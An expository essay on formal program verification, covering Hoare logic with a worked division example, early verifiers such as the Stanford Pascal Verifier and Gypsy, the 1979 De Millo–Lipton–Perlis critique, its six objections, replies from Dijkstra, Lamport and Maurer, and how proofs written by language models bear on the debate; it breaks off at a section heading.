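# Is program verification practical? The 1979 argument of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, and what proofs written by language models change

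## What does it mean to prove a program correct?

Formal verification means proving, in a formal logic, that a program meets its specification. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what the program must do or must never do. The specification of a program that sorts a list might require that no entry of the output is larger than the entry after it, and that the output contains exactly the same entries as the input. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs since the 1960s, because programmers have never found a way to write programs without mistakes, and programs run aircraft, brakes and payment systems.

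For nearly as long, people have disputed whether the practice can work. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, that proofs could never give people the confidence in programs that mathematicians have in theorems. Language models, AI systems trained to predict text, now write many such proofs, which has reopened the question. Answering it requires a fairly exact idea of what a proof about a program is.

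### Testing and proof

Programmers usually run a program to convince themselves that it works. They try some inputs, compare the results with what they expected, fix any errors, and stop when they see no more failures. Tony Hoare estimated in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) that testing often took more than half the time spent on a programming project.

A test shows whether a program works for one input. Donald Good pointed out in *Mechanical Proofs about Computer Programs* (1984) that no finite number of runs supports a firm prediction about an input that nobody has tried. Trying every input would often take too long. A routine that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 quintillion possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years.

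Good compared this with arithmetic. The equation x + y = y + x follows from the definitions of number, addition and equality, so we know it holds for every pair of numbers without trying any. Likewise, a proof about a program covers every input that the specification allows, including the odd ones that no tester would have thought of.

### The method of Floyd and Hoare

The idea of proving a program correct is about as old as the stored-program computer. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces it to a talk Alan Turing gave in Cambridge in 1949. Turing proposed that a programmer attach definite assertions to a routine, which someone could check one at a time and which together would imply that the whole routine is correct.

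Robert Floyd (1967) turned this into a formal method in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*. He drew the program as a flowchart and attached to each arrow a proposition about the values of the variables. Each box then gives a formula, which Floyd named a verification condition. The condition is that if the proposition on the incoming arrow is true and the box executes, the proposition on the outgoing arrow is true. Once someone has proved the condition for every box, it follows by induction on the number of steps that if the first proposition is true, the last will be true when the program reaches it, whatever route the program takes. Floyd credited the idea to Saul Gorn and to Perlis, who twelve years later co-wrote the attack on program proofs.

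Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to the text of programs. The basic unit is an expression now usually written

{P} S {Q}

where S is a piece of program, P is its precondition and Q its postcondition. The expression means that if P is true before S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. The precondition is the duty of whoever uses the program, and the postcondition is what they get in return.

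Hoare then gave a rule for each way of building a program. The rule for assignment, the step that gives a variable a new value, starts from the statement that should be true afterwards. Replacing the variable in that statement with its new value gives what must be true beforehand. For example, r − y ≥ 0 must hold before the step r := r − y if r ≥ 0 is to hold after it. Another rule joins two pieces of program when the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second. A rule of consequence lets the prover replace a precondition by a stronger statement, or a postcondition by a weaker one.

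Loops are harder because nobody knows in advance how many times a loop will run. Hoare's rule relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. The invariant is therefore true after any number of passes, including none. Let P be the invariant, S the body of the loop, and B the test that keeps the loop going. The rule is that if {P and B} S {P}, then {P} while B do S {P and not B}. B must be false at the end because the loop stops only when the test fails.

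### Division by repeated subtraction

Hoare's example was a program that divides a whole number x by a whole number y. It repeatedly subtracts y from x and counts the subtractions.

```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

When the program stops, q should be the quotient and r the remainder. The precondition is x ≥ 0 and y > 0. The postcondition is x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y, which is the definition of division with remainder. Both parts are needed, because a program that always set q to 0 and r to x would satisfy the equation, and one that always set r to 0 would satisfy the inequality.

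The invariant is x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0. For x = 17 and y = 5, the program runs as follows.

| Passes completed | q | r | q·y + r | Is 5 ≤ r? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17 | 0 + 17 = 17 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 5 + 12 = 17 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 10 + 7 = 17 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 15 + 2 = 17 | no |

The program stops with quotient 3 and remainder 2, which is right. So far we have only tested one pair of numbers, but the fourth column shows why the program works. Each pass moves one 5 from r to q·y, so the total stays at 17. We get a proof by replacing the numbers with letters and checking three conditions.

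1. The invariant is true when the loop begins. At that point q = 0 and r = x, so q·y + r = 0·y + x = x. Also r ≥ 0, because the precondition guarantees x ≥ 0.

2. Each pass preserves the invariant. Suppose that x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0, and that the loop runs again, so y ≤ r. The new values are r − y and q + 1. Then (q + 1)·y + (r − y) = q·y + y + r − y = q·y + r = x. The new remainder r − y is not negative, because y ≤ r.

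3. The invariant gives the postcondition when the loop ends. The loop ends only when y ≤ r is false, which means r < y. Together with the invariant, that yields x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y.

The argument does not depend on the values 17 and 5, so it holds for every x ≥ 0 and every y > 0. It took less work than testing a few dozen pairs would have.

This proof does not show that the program stops. None of the three conditions used the assumption y > 0. If y = 0, the test 0 ≤ r is always true, each pass subtracts nothing, and the program runs forever. All three conditions still hold, because {P} S {Q} covers only runs that finish. Computer scientists call this partial correctness. A proof of total correctness also shows that the program stops. Hoare's original proof was of partial correctness. It required only that y be a non-negative integer, and Hoare noted that the rules gave no basis for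 proving that a program terminates.

When y > 0, the loop terminates because r is a whole number that never falls below zero and each pass lowers it by at least 1. The loop can therefore run at most x times. In the table r goes 17, 12, 7, 2. Apt and Olderog call such a quantity a termination function, and Turing had already asked for one in 1949. Floyd gave the general form, a quantity that decreases at every step and takes its values in an ordered set with no infinite descending sequence.

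### Formal proofs and the software that checks them

The proof above is informal, an argument written for human readers, as in a mathematics paper. It leaves the reader to check the algebra. In a formal proof, every step follows a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. Hoare published one for the division program. It has twelve numbered lines, each justified by an axiom, a small lemma of arithmetic, or a rule applied to earlier lines. The program has only five lines, but Hoare wrote that its proof, like all formal proofs, was "excessively tedious".

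Software can do much of the tedious work. A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs; the best known are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Its kernel is the small part that checks every step, and the soundness of the result depends on it. The rest of the proof assistant may be large and full of bugs, but a proof is accepted only if it passes the kernel's checks.

An automated prover is a program that searches for proofs of logical formulas without human help. Dafny and Verus, two tools in which programmers write code and specification side by side, use such provers. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide every mathematical statement, so an automated prover will sometimes fail to prove a true formula. It often succeeds on the formulas that come from ordinary programs.

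Filliâtre's *Euclidean division*, a version of Hoare's example for the verification tool Why3, shows how the work is divided in practice. The code has four annotations: the precondition, the postcondition, the invariant, and r as the quantity that decreases. The tool can compute the conditions to prove from these annotations, and for a program like this one they are routine algebra. Somebody still has to find the invariant, a step that Apt and Olderog single out as essential to the proof.

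A language model can write the code, the specification, the invariants, or the formal proof. The essay *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), by a researcher who works on verified compilers, explains why we can trust a proof without trusting the model that wrote it. The proof assistant checks the proof and rejects any wrong step, no matter who or what wrote it.

A proof checker cannot confirm everything that a verified program depends on. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the program to behave as proved: the specification, the kernel, the model of the machine, the hardware, and any unverified code. For the division program, the postcondition must express what the user means by division. If the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, is unverified, it must be trusted to translate the loop correctly. The processor must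 subtract as the axioms of arithmetic require. Hoare took care over this last point, choosing nine axioms that hold for both the integers of mathematics and the limited range of non-negative integers that a computer can store.

### Full correctness and narrower properties

The specification of the division program is as strong as it could be, because for any permitted x and y, exactly one pair of values for q and r satisfies it. When a specification allows only one result for each permitted input, a proof that the program meets it establishes full functional correctness.

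Many proofs cover only part of what a program should do. Good compared a full specification to y = f(x), which fixes y for every x, and a partial one to y < x, which only limits y. A common narrow property is that a program never reads outside its memory. Take a program that adds up the entries A[1] to A[N] of an array, a numbered row of stored values, with i as the position it is reading. Proving that 1 ≤ i ≤ N whenever the program reads A[i] shows that it stays inside the array. A program that skipped every second entry would also have this property, although its sum would be wrong. Such properties are attractive because they are short and much the same for every program, whereas hardly anyone could write down in logic everything that a word processor should do. The blog post *Verification controversy* (2010) describes a turn in the field towards narrow claims like these, for example that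 a value stays within a certain range, or that two flags are never both true.

So "verified" means little unless the reader knows which property someone proved. Proving a narrow property does not show that the program's results are right, and even a proof that the results are right may leave some narrow property unproved, as happened with a famous proof of the 1970s.

### What verifiers could do before 1979

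Hoare did that proof entirely by hand and published it in 1971. The program, FIND, rearranges an array so that nothing to the left of a chosen position is larger than the element there and nothing to the right is smaller, which is a quick way to find a median without sorting. Its loops are nested three deep. In *Formal Proof of a Program*, Filliâtre (2001) went through Hoare's argument while redoing it in Coq. Hoare had stated invariants and proved the main result lemma by lemma, but his proof of termination was partly informal. He argued that the program loses no elements because it only ever swaps two of them. He also noted that one should prove that every index stays within the array, but did not do so. The Coq version required proving 22 conditions, and those for the main result closely matched Hoare's lemmas.

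Floyd had already suggested in 1967 that a machine might do most of this, with the programmer marking the entrances and one point in each innermost loop. At Stanford, *Automatic Program Verification I* (Igarashi, London and Luckham, 1973) described a logical basis for such a system and an implementation. The Stanford Pascal Verifier grew out of this work. The *Stanford Pascal Verifier User Manual* (Luckham, German and colleagues, 1979) called it a prototype with "inadequacies and shortcomings". The manual is dated March 1979, two months before the paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis appeared.

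To use the system, a programmer wrote entry and exit assertions for each procedure and an invariant for each loop. One part of the system turned the program into verification conditions, one for each path through the code. A prover then tried to prove each condition and returned "true", "false" or a simplified formula that it could not settle. If it returned a formula, the programmer had to work out whether the code had a bug, an assertion was too weak, or the prover lacked some mathematical fact, then fix the problem and run the system again. Ideally, each round took about a minute for a one-page program.

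The manual's examples include small programs that find a greatest common divisor, find the largest element of an array and perform a bubble sort, as well as a larger one, a parser. Even the small programs needed help from the user. When the facts about common divisors were stated in one natural way, the prover failed on two conditions, and it succeeded after the user rephrased the fact that gcd(x, y) = gcd(y, x). A thesis by German (1981), which drew on experience with the system, used a four-page program as its detailed example.

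Generating the verification conditions was straightforward, but Davis and Schwartz (1977) expected that proving them would take the most labour, given the state and prospects of automatic provers at the time. Proof assistants were little help yet. Automath dated from 1967 and LCF from the 1970s, but Coq and Isabelle arrived only in the mid-1980s.

The other ambitious system of the period was Gypsy, at the University of Texas, which combined a programming language with a specification language, a generator of conditions and an interactive proof checker. To handle large programs, Gypsy let a proof about one component use only the specifications of the components it called, not their code. An engineer could therefore prove the top level of a design before the lower levels were written. The language was described on paper by 1978. Good's *The Proof of a Distributed System in Gypsy* describes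 its first major trial, 4,211 lines of code connecting a computer to the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The paper appeared in 1982, too late to be considered in the 1979 argument.

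## What did De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue?

The people who built systems like Gypsy and the Stanford verifier wanted programming to become more like mathematics. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) replied that perhaps it should, but that their opponents misunderstood mathematics. Mathematicians hardly ever write formal proofs. They write informal ones, which other mathematicians read, discuss, rework and use until the community is satisfied that the theorem is true. The three authors called this a social process. They thought nothing like it could happen to formal proofs about programs, which they called verifications. For this reason, they thought program verification was "bound to fail".

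De Millo, Lipton and Perlis presented a first version of the paper, under the same title, at a 1977 conference on programming languages. They submitted it that April to the *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of computing's main professional society, according to *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), the letters that the magazine printed that November with their response. Perlis, who won the first Turing Award in 1966, died in 1990. De Millo and Lipton were still defending the paper in June 2021, at an online debate. *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021), a blog post, says it was not really a debate because both speakers and the moderator agreed.

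The paper is a polemic, full of jokes and overlapping complaints. It contains six separate objections.

### 1. Nobody will read the proofs

An informal proof can look convincing and still be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. It stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo and colleagues also described two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that describes a shape. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, though both badly wanted to. A third group produced a proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider. In the 1977 version of the paper, De Millo and colleagues also reported that one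 of the Americans was so unsettled that he gave up mathematics.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis concluded that a proof does little on its own to make a theorem believable, and that people come to believe the theorem through what they do with the proof afterwards. In 1977 they listed seven of these activities: mathematicians read a proof; referee, publish and review it; discuss it; put it into their own words; generalise the result; use it; and connect it with other theorems. Forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen used in 1964 to prove a theorem in set theory, went through most of these. Hardly anyone understood Cohen's proof at first, but other logicians then restated the idea in algebraic terms, connected it to things they already knew, and generalised it. By 1976, according to De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, half the papers in a random selection from the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* made essential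 use of forcing.

However, the stories about errors also show weaknesses in the social process. Kempe's readers missed the flaw for eleven years, and two groups of motivated specialists failed to find a mistake that had to be in one of two proofs. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis accepted that mathematicians make mistakes, but argued that other mathematicians, rather than formal logic, correct them.

Mathematicians can give this much attention to only a few theorems. Stanislaw Ulam estimated that they published 200,000 a year, and readers ignore most of them. De Millo and colleagues argued that mathematicians select theorems first for simplicity. An important theorem usually has the form "every A is a B" and seldom has five conditions, three exceptions and a list of special cases. Theorems about real programs have such complications because real programs deal with untidy human business.

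De Millo, Lipton and Perlis printed one verification condition as an example. It is for a program that computes a fast Fourier transform, a standard way of splitting a signal into frequencies. The program was written in MADCAP, a very high-level language of the sort that some people hoped would make verifications interesting enough to read. The condition has five numbered hypotheses, which define various sets and vectors of numbers, and four conclusions, which are equations between sets or vectors. Most readers need some time just to parse it, whereas each of the three conditions for the division program takes a line or two of school algebra. It is also only one step in verifying one program. They wrote that the verification of even a small program could run to dozens of pages without "a light moment or a spark of wit", and that nobody would explain one to a friend on a paper napkin.

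Some advocates of verification conceded that it was not worth the work for most programs, but made an exception for air-traffic control, missiles and space flight. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that nobody would read the verification of a real system, however much was at stake, and that an unread verification was worthless.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also used the example of *Principia Mathematica*, published in the 1910s, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic in small steps governed by fixed rules. They granted that it showed how to reduce ordinary proofs to formal ones, but it took three enormous volumes and did not get beyond the elementary facts of arithmetic. They concluded that formal proof is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. That conclusion depends on people doing the work by hand, as Whitehead and Russell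 had to.

De Millo and colleagues summed up their disagreement with the verifiers in two tables. The first gives the analogy they attributed to the verifiers.

| Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|
| theorem | program |
| proof | verification |

The second gives their own.

| Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|
| theorem | specification |
| proof | program |
| imaginary formal demonstration | verification |

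De Millo, Lipton and Perlis compared a specification to a theorem, because each is a claim about what can be done. They compared a program, which is the way to do it, to an informal proof, because people write both and other people read them. A verification corresponds to a complete formal derivation, which mathematicians believe exists in principle but almost never write down. If mathematics does well without these derivations, they argued, programming should be able to do without verifications.

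Probably no one held the view in the first table. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, noted that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis gave no source for it, and found it hard to imagine a verification researcher being comfortable with it. They also wrote that researchers on computer-checked proof were already working from a more refined form of the second table. The University of Edinburgh's teaching notes, *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper*, call the first table a straw man.

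The argument depends more on a step that neither table shows, from the need for readers in mathematics to the same need in program verification. Mathematicians need other readers partly because informal proofs leave things out, and a reader may notice that something omitted is false. A formal proof omits nothing, and a machine can check every step, so the second need does not follow from the first. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, the social process may be an imperfect substitute for formal proofs that nobody could produce by hand. The notes describe it as surprising that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis did not discuss this, since they had rehearsed their argument before hostile audiences.

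### 2. Full automation is out of reach, and trusting it would be blind faith

De Millo and colleagues thought fully automatic verification, which would remove the need for people to read verifications, was "out of the question". They cited results in complexity theory on how long formal proofs of some simple statements must be, and saw no reason to expect proofs about programs to be shorter.

Otherwise they relied on what researchers in verification had said. Ralph London, co-author of the 1973 paper behind the Stanford system, spoke of an "out-to-lunch" verifier, one that could grind out proofs while its user was away, and doubted that anyone could build a reasonably reliable one. Another group had suggested hiring teams of "grunt mathematicians" to check verification conditions. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis took these remarks as a sign of how far off automation was. The evidence is thin,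 because what a few specialists expected in the mid-1970s is a poor guide to what later machines would be able to do.

They then supposed that somebody had built such a verifier. A programmer feeds in a 300-line package that handles input and output, and comes back several hours later to find a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED". These figures are invented, though people sometimes repeat them as if someone had measured them. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis asked why the programmer should believe the message. Nobody would ever read the 20,000 lines, so nobody could discuss or improve them, and the programmer could accept the verdict only on faith.

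De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that the message would in fact be "NOT VERIFIED". The programmer would change something, try again and get the same answer, forever, because, they argued, every complicated thing people make has flaws. Existing tools were already more helpful than that. The Stanford verifier, for example, returned simplified formulas that gave the programmer something to work from.

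A person and a machine might also share the work, as they do with a proof assistant. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis dismissed this idea in a few sentences in 1977, writing that the human prover would still make mistakes and that no social process would ever catch them. Their objection holds for a badly chosen specification, but not for a wrong step in the proof, which the machine would reject.

### 3. Requirements are informal

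A program starts from an informal requirement, such as a company wanting its staff paid correctly or a pilot wanting the flaps to move when the lever does. Somebody has to turn that requirement into a formal specification. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that this step must itself be informal, because the requirement is. Even a formal proof that the program meets its specification therefore cannot show that the specification captures what somebody had in mind.

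They called this a fundamental logical objection, but said that, as antiformalists, they would not reject verification because of it. An informal step did not bother them, but they asked how it fitted the views of people who hoped that formal proof would replace informal judgement. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, condensed this part of the argument into a question: "Who proves that the specification is correct?"

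A second difficulty is that a program and its specification are not independent. Comparing them is informative if they have separate origins, but in practice, when a program fails, programmers change it in light of the specification or change the specification in light of what the program did.

For example, suppose the first specification of the division program allowed y = 0 and required the program always to stop. The proof would fail at y = 0. The programmer could fix the proof either by adding a test for zero to the code or by adding y > 0 to the precondition and leaving the code alone. If users will type in zeros, only the first change gives them a program that works, but the proof does not show which change was right. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought revision unavoidable, and concluded that agreement between a much-revised program and a much-revised specification is worth less than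 it seems.

Real specifications are also large and strange. The French national railway's payroll had more than 3,000 pay rates, which depended partly on whether the train was going uphill or downhill. Specifications for compilers and operating systems filled volumes, and nobody believed they were complete.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that for some useful programs, nobody could write a specification of the right kind. Their example was the Reverse Cuthill–McKee algorithm, which rearranges large tables of numbers that are mostly zeros so that computers can work on them more efficiently. Engineers knew from tests and daily use that it did better than the plain Cuthill–McKee algorithm years before anyone explained why with an informal mathematical proof. In the meantime, they wrote, programmers "perversely went on using it". The example shows that people can reasonably rely on code without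 a proof that it is good, but it does not quite show that the code was unverifiable. One could prove that a program rearranges a table without losing any entries, and leave open how much time this saves.

In one of the letters, Joshua Turner observed that a formal specification is as long and as error-prone as a program. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis agreed in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, and asked why anyone would bother to write the program if specifications were easier to get right. But a specification can replace the program only if it can be run, and many cannot. For example, the postcondition x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y defines the quotient q and remainder r exactly but gives no method for finding them. It is also shorter than the program and easier to check by eye, though a specification listing 3,000 pay rates would not be.

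### 4. Small proofs do not add up to large ones

According to De Millo and colleagues, the verifiers hoped to move from small programs like FIND to harder algorithms, and reasoned that because large systems consist of algorithms and small programs, the proof of a large system would be the sum of many small proofs.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis did not object to the hope of proving harder algorithms correct. Mathematicians had been proving algorithms correct since long before computers, and reading each other's proofs with interest. But they denied that large systems consist of algorithms, so they did not expect success with algorithms to carry over, just as looking after one sleeping child for an hour does not scale up to raising a family of ten. They cited an estimate, without saying whose, that more than half the code in any real production system deals with user interfaces and error messages,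 and they considered such code unverifiable by definition. They described the rest as full of patches and special cases. The specification of an algorithm is short, applies everywhere and stays the same for decades or centuries, while that of a billing system may be as long as the system itself, applies to one company and can change daily.

In an anecdote that appears only in the 1977 version, Jim Morris put a fast algorithm for finding a word in a text into a text editor at Berkeley and proved the algorithm correct. Later, a systems programmer who did not understand it replaced it with a much slower one. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis concluded that working programmers will choose code they think they understand over better code with a proof.

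Logically, proofs of parts can make up a proof of the whole, as in Hoare's rule for joining two pieces of program. Gypsy relied on the same principle. The objection has force only if real systems do not divide into parts with short, clean specifications. As evidence that they do not, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis could point out that nobody had verified, say, a system that printed real cheques and was written in Cobol, the usual language of business computing. Verifiers had said their progress was slow because they were only beginning to understand loop invariants, but commercial programs contain hardly any loops. Since no such system had been verified, the three saw little reason to expect that many would be.

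### 5. A proof does not carry over to a changed program

De Millo and colleagues concluded that programs lack continuity, meaning that a small change in the text does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. Altering one line of a program, or even one bit, can wreck it unpredictably, while a large change sometimes makes no visible difference. They compared a large system to the past in a science-fiction story, where a time traveller crushes a butterfly and comes home to a different world.

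De Millo, Lipton and Perlis granted that a sufficiently fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important piece of software if the software would then stay unchanged. But owners need to maintain and modify working software. The three authors saw "no reason to believe" that verifying the modified program would be any easier than verifying the original, or that a verification could be transferred even to a program that differed by a single line.

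They had shown only that if changing one line can break a program, somebody has to check the new version. How much of the old proof still holds depends on how the program and its proof are built. In the division program, a programmer who counts down from a given number instead of up from zero must change the invariant but can keep the argument about the remainder. The paper gives no example of someone changing a verified program and recording the work of repairing the proof.

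This objection also supports the one about readers. Mathematicians read each other's proofs partly to borrow from them. If verifications are unrelated to one another, a verifier has no reason to read a colleague's work, and no community can form.

### 6. Verified does not mean reliable

Finally, De Millo and colleagues considered what a programmer learns from a correct "VERIFIED" message. The programmer then knows that the program meets its specification, but still does not know how dependable or safe it is, within what limits it will work, or what it will do outside them.

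De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought a proof could even do harm, because designers who feel certain that a structure is sound tend to remove its safeguards, so when it does fail, it fails badly. They called this the Titanic effect. As evidence, they cited a remark by the designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification. The designers said they had made no special provision for errors that occur while a program runs, because they expected every Euclid program to be verified and therefore free of such errors.

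Engineers, in contrast, never take "reliable" to mean "perfect". They cannot deduce by logic that a bridge will stand, so they estimate the loads it will meet, design it to bear much more, and reuse designs that have lasted. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wanted programmers to take the same attitude. Their example was SYNCHEM, a program that worked out ways to synthesise organic chemicals. If the synthesis produced the chemical, the program worked. They could not see how anyone would begin to formalise that standard, or what a proof would add.

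De Millo, Lipton and Perlis put the point more sharply in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, their response to the letters. They wrote that the only potential virtue of proving programs lay in the hope of perfection. Anyone who claimed instead that an imperfect proof can raise confidence, or that an unfinished one can help find errors, would have to show it. They knew of no objective evidence that verification did this as well as even ad hoc testing, only testimonials from verifiers. Their demand for evidence was fair, and experiments could meet it.

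### Which objections can facts refute?

Some of these are predictions, and others are claims about what a proof is. Most of them mix the two.

| Objection | What facts could refute | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unread proofs | People will never read, discuss or reuse verifications | A proof that nobody has read gives no reason for belief |
| 2. Automation | No machine will verify real programs unaided | Accepting a machine's verdict is blind faith |
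| 3. Informal requirements | Nobody can write usable specifications for most real software | No formal proof can show that a specification matches what people want |
| 4. Scale | Nobody will verify a production system | |
| 5. Change | Verifying a modified program is as hard as starting again | |
| 6. Reliability | Designers who trust proofs will build more fragile systems | Meeting a specification is not the same as being reliable |

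De Millo and colleagues declared it basically impossible to verify any system large and flexible enough for a real task, so a single verified system of that kind in daily use would refute their prediction about scale. Records of how long people take to repair proofs when programs change would test their prediction about change. No experiment could overturn their point that a formal proof starts from a formula, not from what people want the program to do. Better methods can only reduce the mistakes people make in translating what they want into a formula.

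The remaining claims about unread proofs and blind faith are less secure than they look. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis called faith in a verifier blind because it would lack "any real-world basis". If verified programs turned out over many years to fail much less often than others, that record would be a real-world basis, even if nobody had read the proofs. We trust pocket calculators on similar grounds. The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, treated the argument as one about social practice, that there are too many programs, the proofs are too long and boring, and too few people want to read them. These facts about people and their time could change. Barwise contrasted this argument with the philosopher James Fetzer's later claim that verification is impossible in principle.

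De Millo, Lipton and Perlis state their thesis more strongly in the body of the paper than in the abstract. They write in the body that verification is "bound to fail", but in the abstract they claim only that formal verifications, "no matter how obtained", will not play the same key role in computer science and software engineering as proofs do in mathematics. A few verified systems would contradict the first claim but not the second.

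The words "no matter how obtained" are important now because they extend the thesis of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis to proofs from any source, whether a graduate student, an automated prover or a language model, though the three could not have had language models in mind. A machine that wrote correct proofs with little effort would refute their prediction about automation. It would not by itself refute the thesis in the paper's abstract, which depends on what people can do with a proof once they have it.

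According to the University of Edinburgh notes, the argument concerns proofs of full functional correctness. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis did not discuss proofs of narrower properties, such as proofs that a program never stops with a run-time error, and several of their objections hardly apply to those.

### What they conceded and what they proposed

Despite its mockery, the paper concedes several points. De Millo and colleagues called the desire to make programs correct "constructive and valuable". They objected to treating verification as the only way forward, not to research on it, and they allowed that they might be wholly wrong. They also accepted proofs of algorithms without reservation. When W. D. Maurer, a verifier, wrote to the magazine about how exciting it was to work out why an 11-line sorting program always stops, they replied in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* that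 this proved their point. They said Maurer had kept thinking about the program because it was short and interesting. They doubted that anyone would do the same for a report-writing program deep inside a company's accounting software, which they described as valuable but very boring.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis mainly proposed aiming for reliability instead of perfection, and achieving it by exposing software to something like the social process of mathematics. They wanted programmers to build general components that many people use, since each use tests the component and gives someone a reason to examine it. They praised Donald Knuth's work on collecting and explaining generally useful algorithms, and F. T. Baker's method of organising programmers into teams that open their code to one another. They also asked programming language designers not to put ease of verification above everything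 else. They offered no figures showing that any of this makes software more reliable, although they demanded such evidence from the verifiers.

In the 1977 version, De Millo and colleagues also suggested that people write informal proofs about general algorithms, in a higher-level language than the program's, so that others could read them, learn from them and apply them to particular programs. They thought such proofs, combined with engineering methods, "may yet succeed", and saw considerable evidence that verification could enter the social process after all. By 1979 they had dropped both the proposal and the optimism.

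## How did defenders of verification reply?

Edsger Dijkstra, who won the Turing Award in 1972 and campaigned for a mathematical approach to programming, answered the 1977 version of the paper in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. Much of the note is abuse. Dijkstra called the paper very ugly, mocked its English, and wrote four times that it had the marks of a political pamphlet. He also guessed that its authors might feel threatened because they worked with APL, a terse programming language that perhaps did not lend itself to proofs. Even if he was right, that has no bearing on whether their argument was sound. The rest contains arguments, mostly about whether proofs of programs have to be long and unreadable.

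*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* contains eleven letters responding to the 1979 version. Nine broadly sided with the paper. The other two, from Leslie Lamport of SRI International and W. D. Maurer of George Washington University, defended verification. Lamport made a single point about published programs. Maurer replied to fourteen passages and was the only defender to say much about large programs or programs that change.

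### Do people read proofs about programs?

Dijkstra agreed that mathematicians need to communicate and that long formal proofs convince nobody, but he denied that proofs about programs had to be long. He called the paper's imaginary verifier, which produced about 66 lines of proof for each line of code, a caricature. He wrote that researchers were busy exchanging elegant ways to prove programs correct, and that a good formal treatment is the most concise way to convey an argument. He said everyone knew of cases in which a proof had dramatically increased confidence in software, but he named none. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis answered that they refused to concede this had ever happened with real software.

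Maurer did offer a case, in which a colleague could not work out why a program for sorting 100 numbers always stops. The program compares the number in position I with the next one and swaps them if they are out of order. After a swap it steps back one place, unless it is already at the start, and otherwise it steps forward. Because I both rises and falls, it cannot serve as a termination function. On the motorway, Maurer thought of counting U, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are out of order, and drove back to tell the colleague. Each swap lowers U by 1, but U stays the same when there is no swap, so Maurer adjusted the quantity to 2U − I + 99, which falls at every step.

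| What the program does | Change in U | Change in I | Change in 2U − I + 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap, steps forward | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Swap at the start, steps forward | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Swap elsewhere, steps back | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The quantity falls every time. It is never negative while the loop is running, because U is at least 0 and I is at most 99, so the program stops. One person had been eager to explain this proof about a program to another, which De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had said would never happen. They thought the program unusually interesting, and added that Lamport and Maurer could not tell algorithms from programs.

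That charge was unfair to Lamport, whose letter distinguishes in a footnote between an algorithm, which is a general method, and a program, which is code that a computer can run. The issue that carried the paper had also carried the society's rules for publishing what it called algorithms, which were really programs. The rules covered dialects of the programming language Fortran, indentation and comments, but did not require any demonstration that a program was correct. Lamport compared this with geometry before Euclid, when people could only test a theorem on a few diagrams. He thought a program without a proof was like a conjecture, and that a journal should publish one only if it was exceptional.

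Lamport asked for informal proofs that people could read. He borrowed the paper's language, proposing to settle for "the frail, human standards of mathematicians". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied that their view was the opposite of his, and quoted the philosopher Imre Lakatos on how the feeling of certainty stops knowledge from growing. But Lamport had not asked for certainty, and the three had themselves recommended informal proofs of general algorithms in 1977.

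In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport explained that he had written it to get the rules changed, and that the magazine had printed it as a rebuttal. He thought De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's paper contained excellent observations but offered a false choice between a sensible engineering approach that ignored verification completely and an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted. He admitted that there were quite a few such supporters. His own proposal lay between the two, so the paper's main argument hardly applied to it. However, his proposal didn't help with software so long and dull that nobody would want to read a proof about it.

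Dijkstra and a supporter of the paper both noticed a weakness in its account of mathematics. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had compared theorems with the output of Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers, which can show that a large number is prime, with a tiny, calculable chance of error. Dijkstra objected that Rabin's "probable" is a mathematical term, whereas the paper's "believable" depends on human fallibility. J. van den Bos, who otherwise thought the authors had made a good case, asked what probability anyone would give a theorem and whether it would rise with each successful use, but the authors did not say.

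### Could people trust a machine instead?

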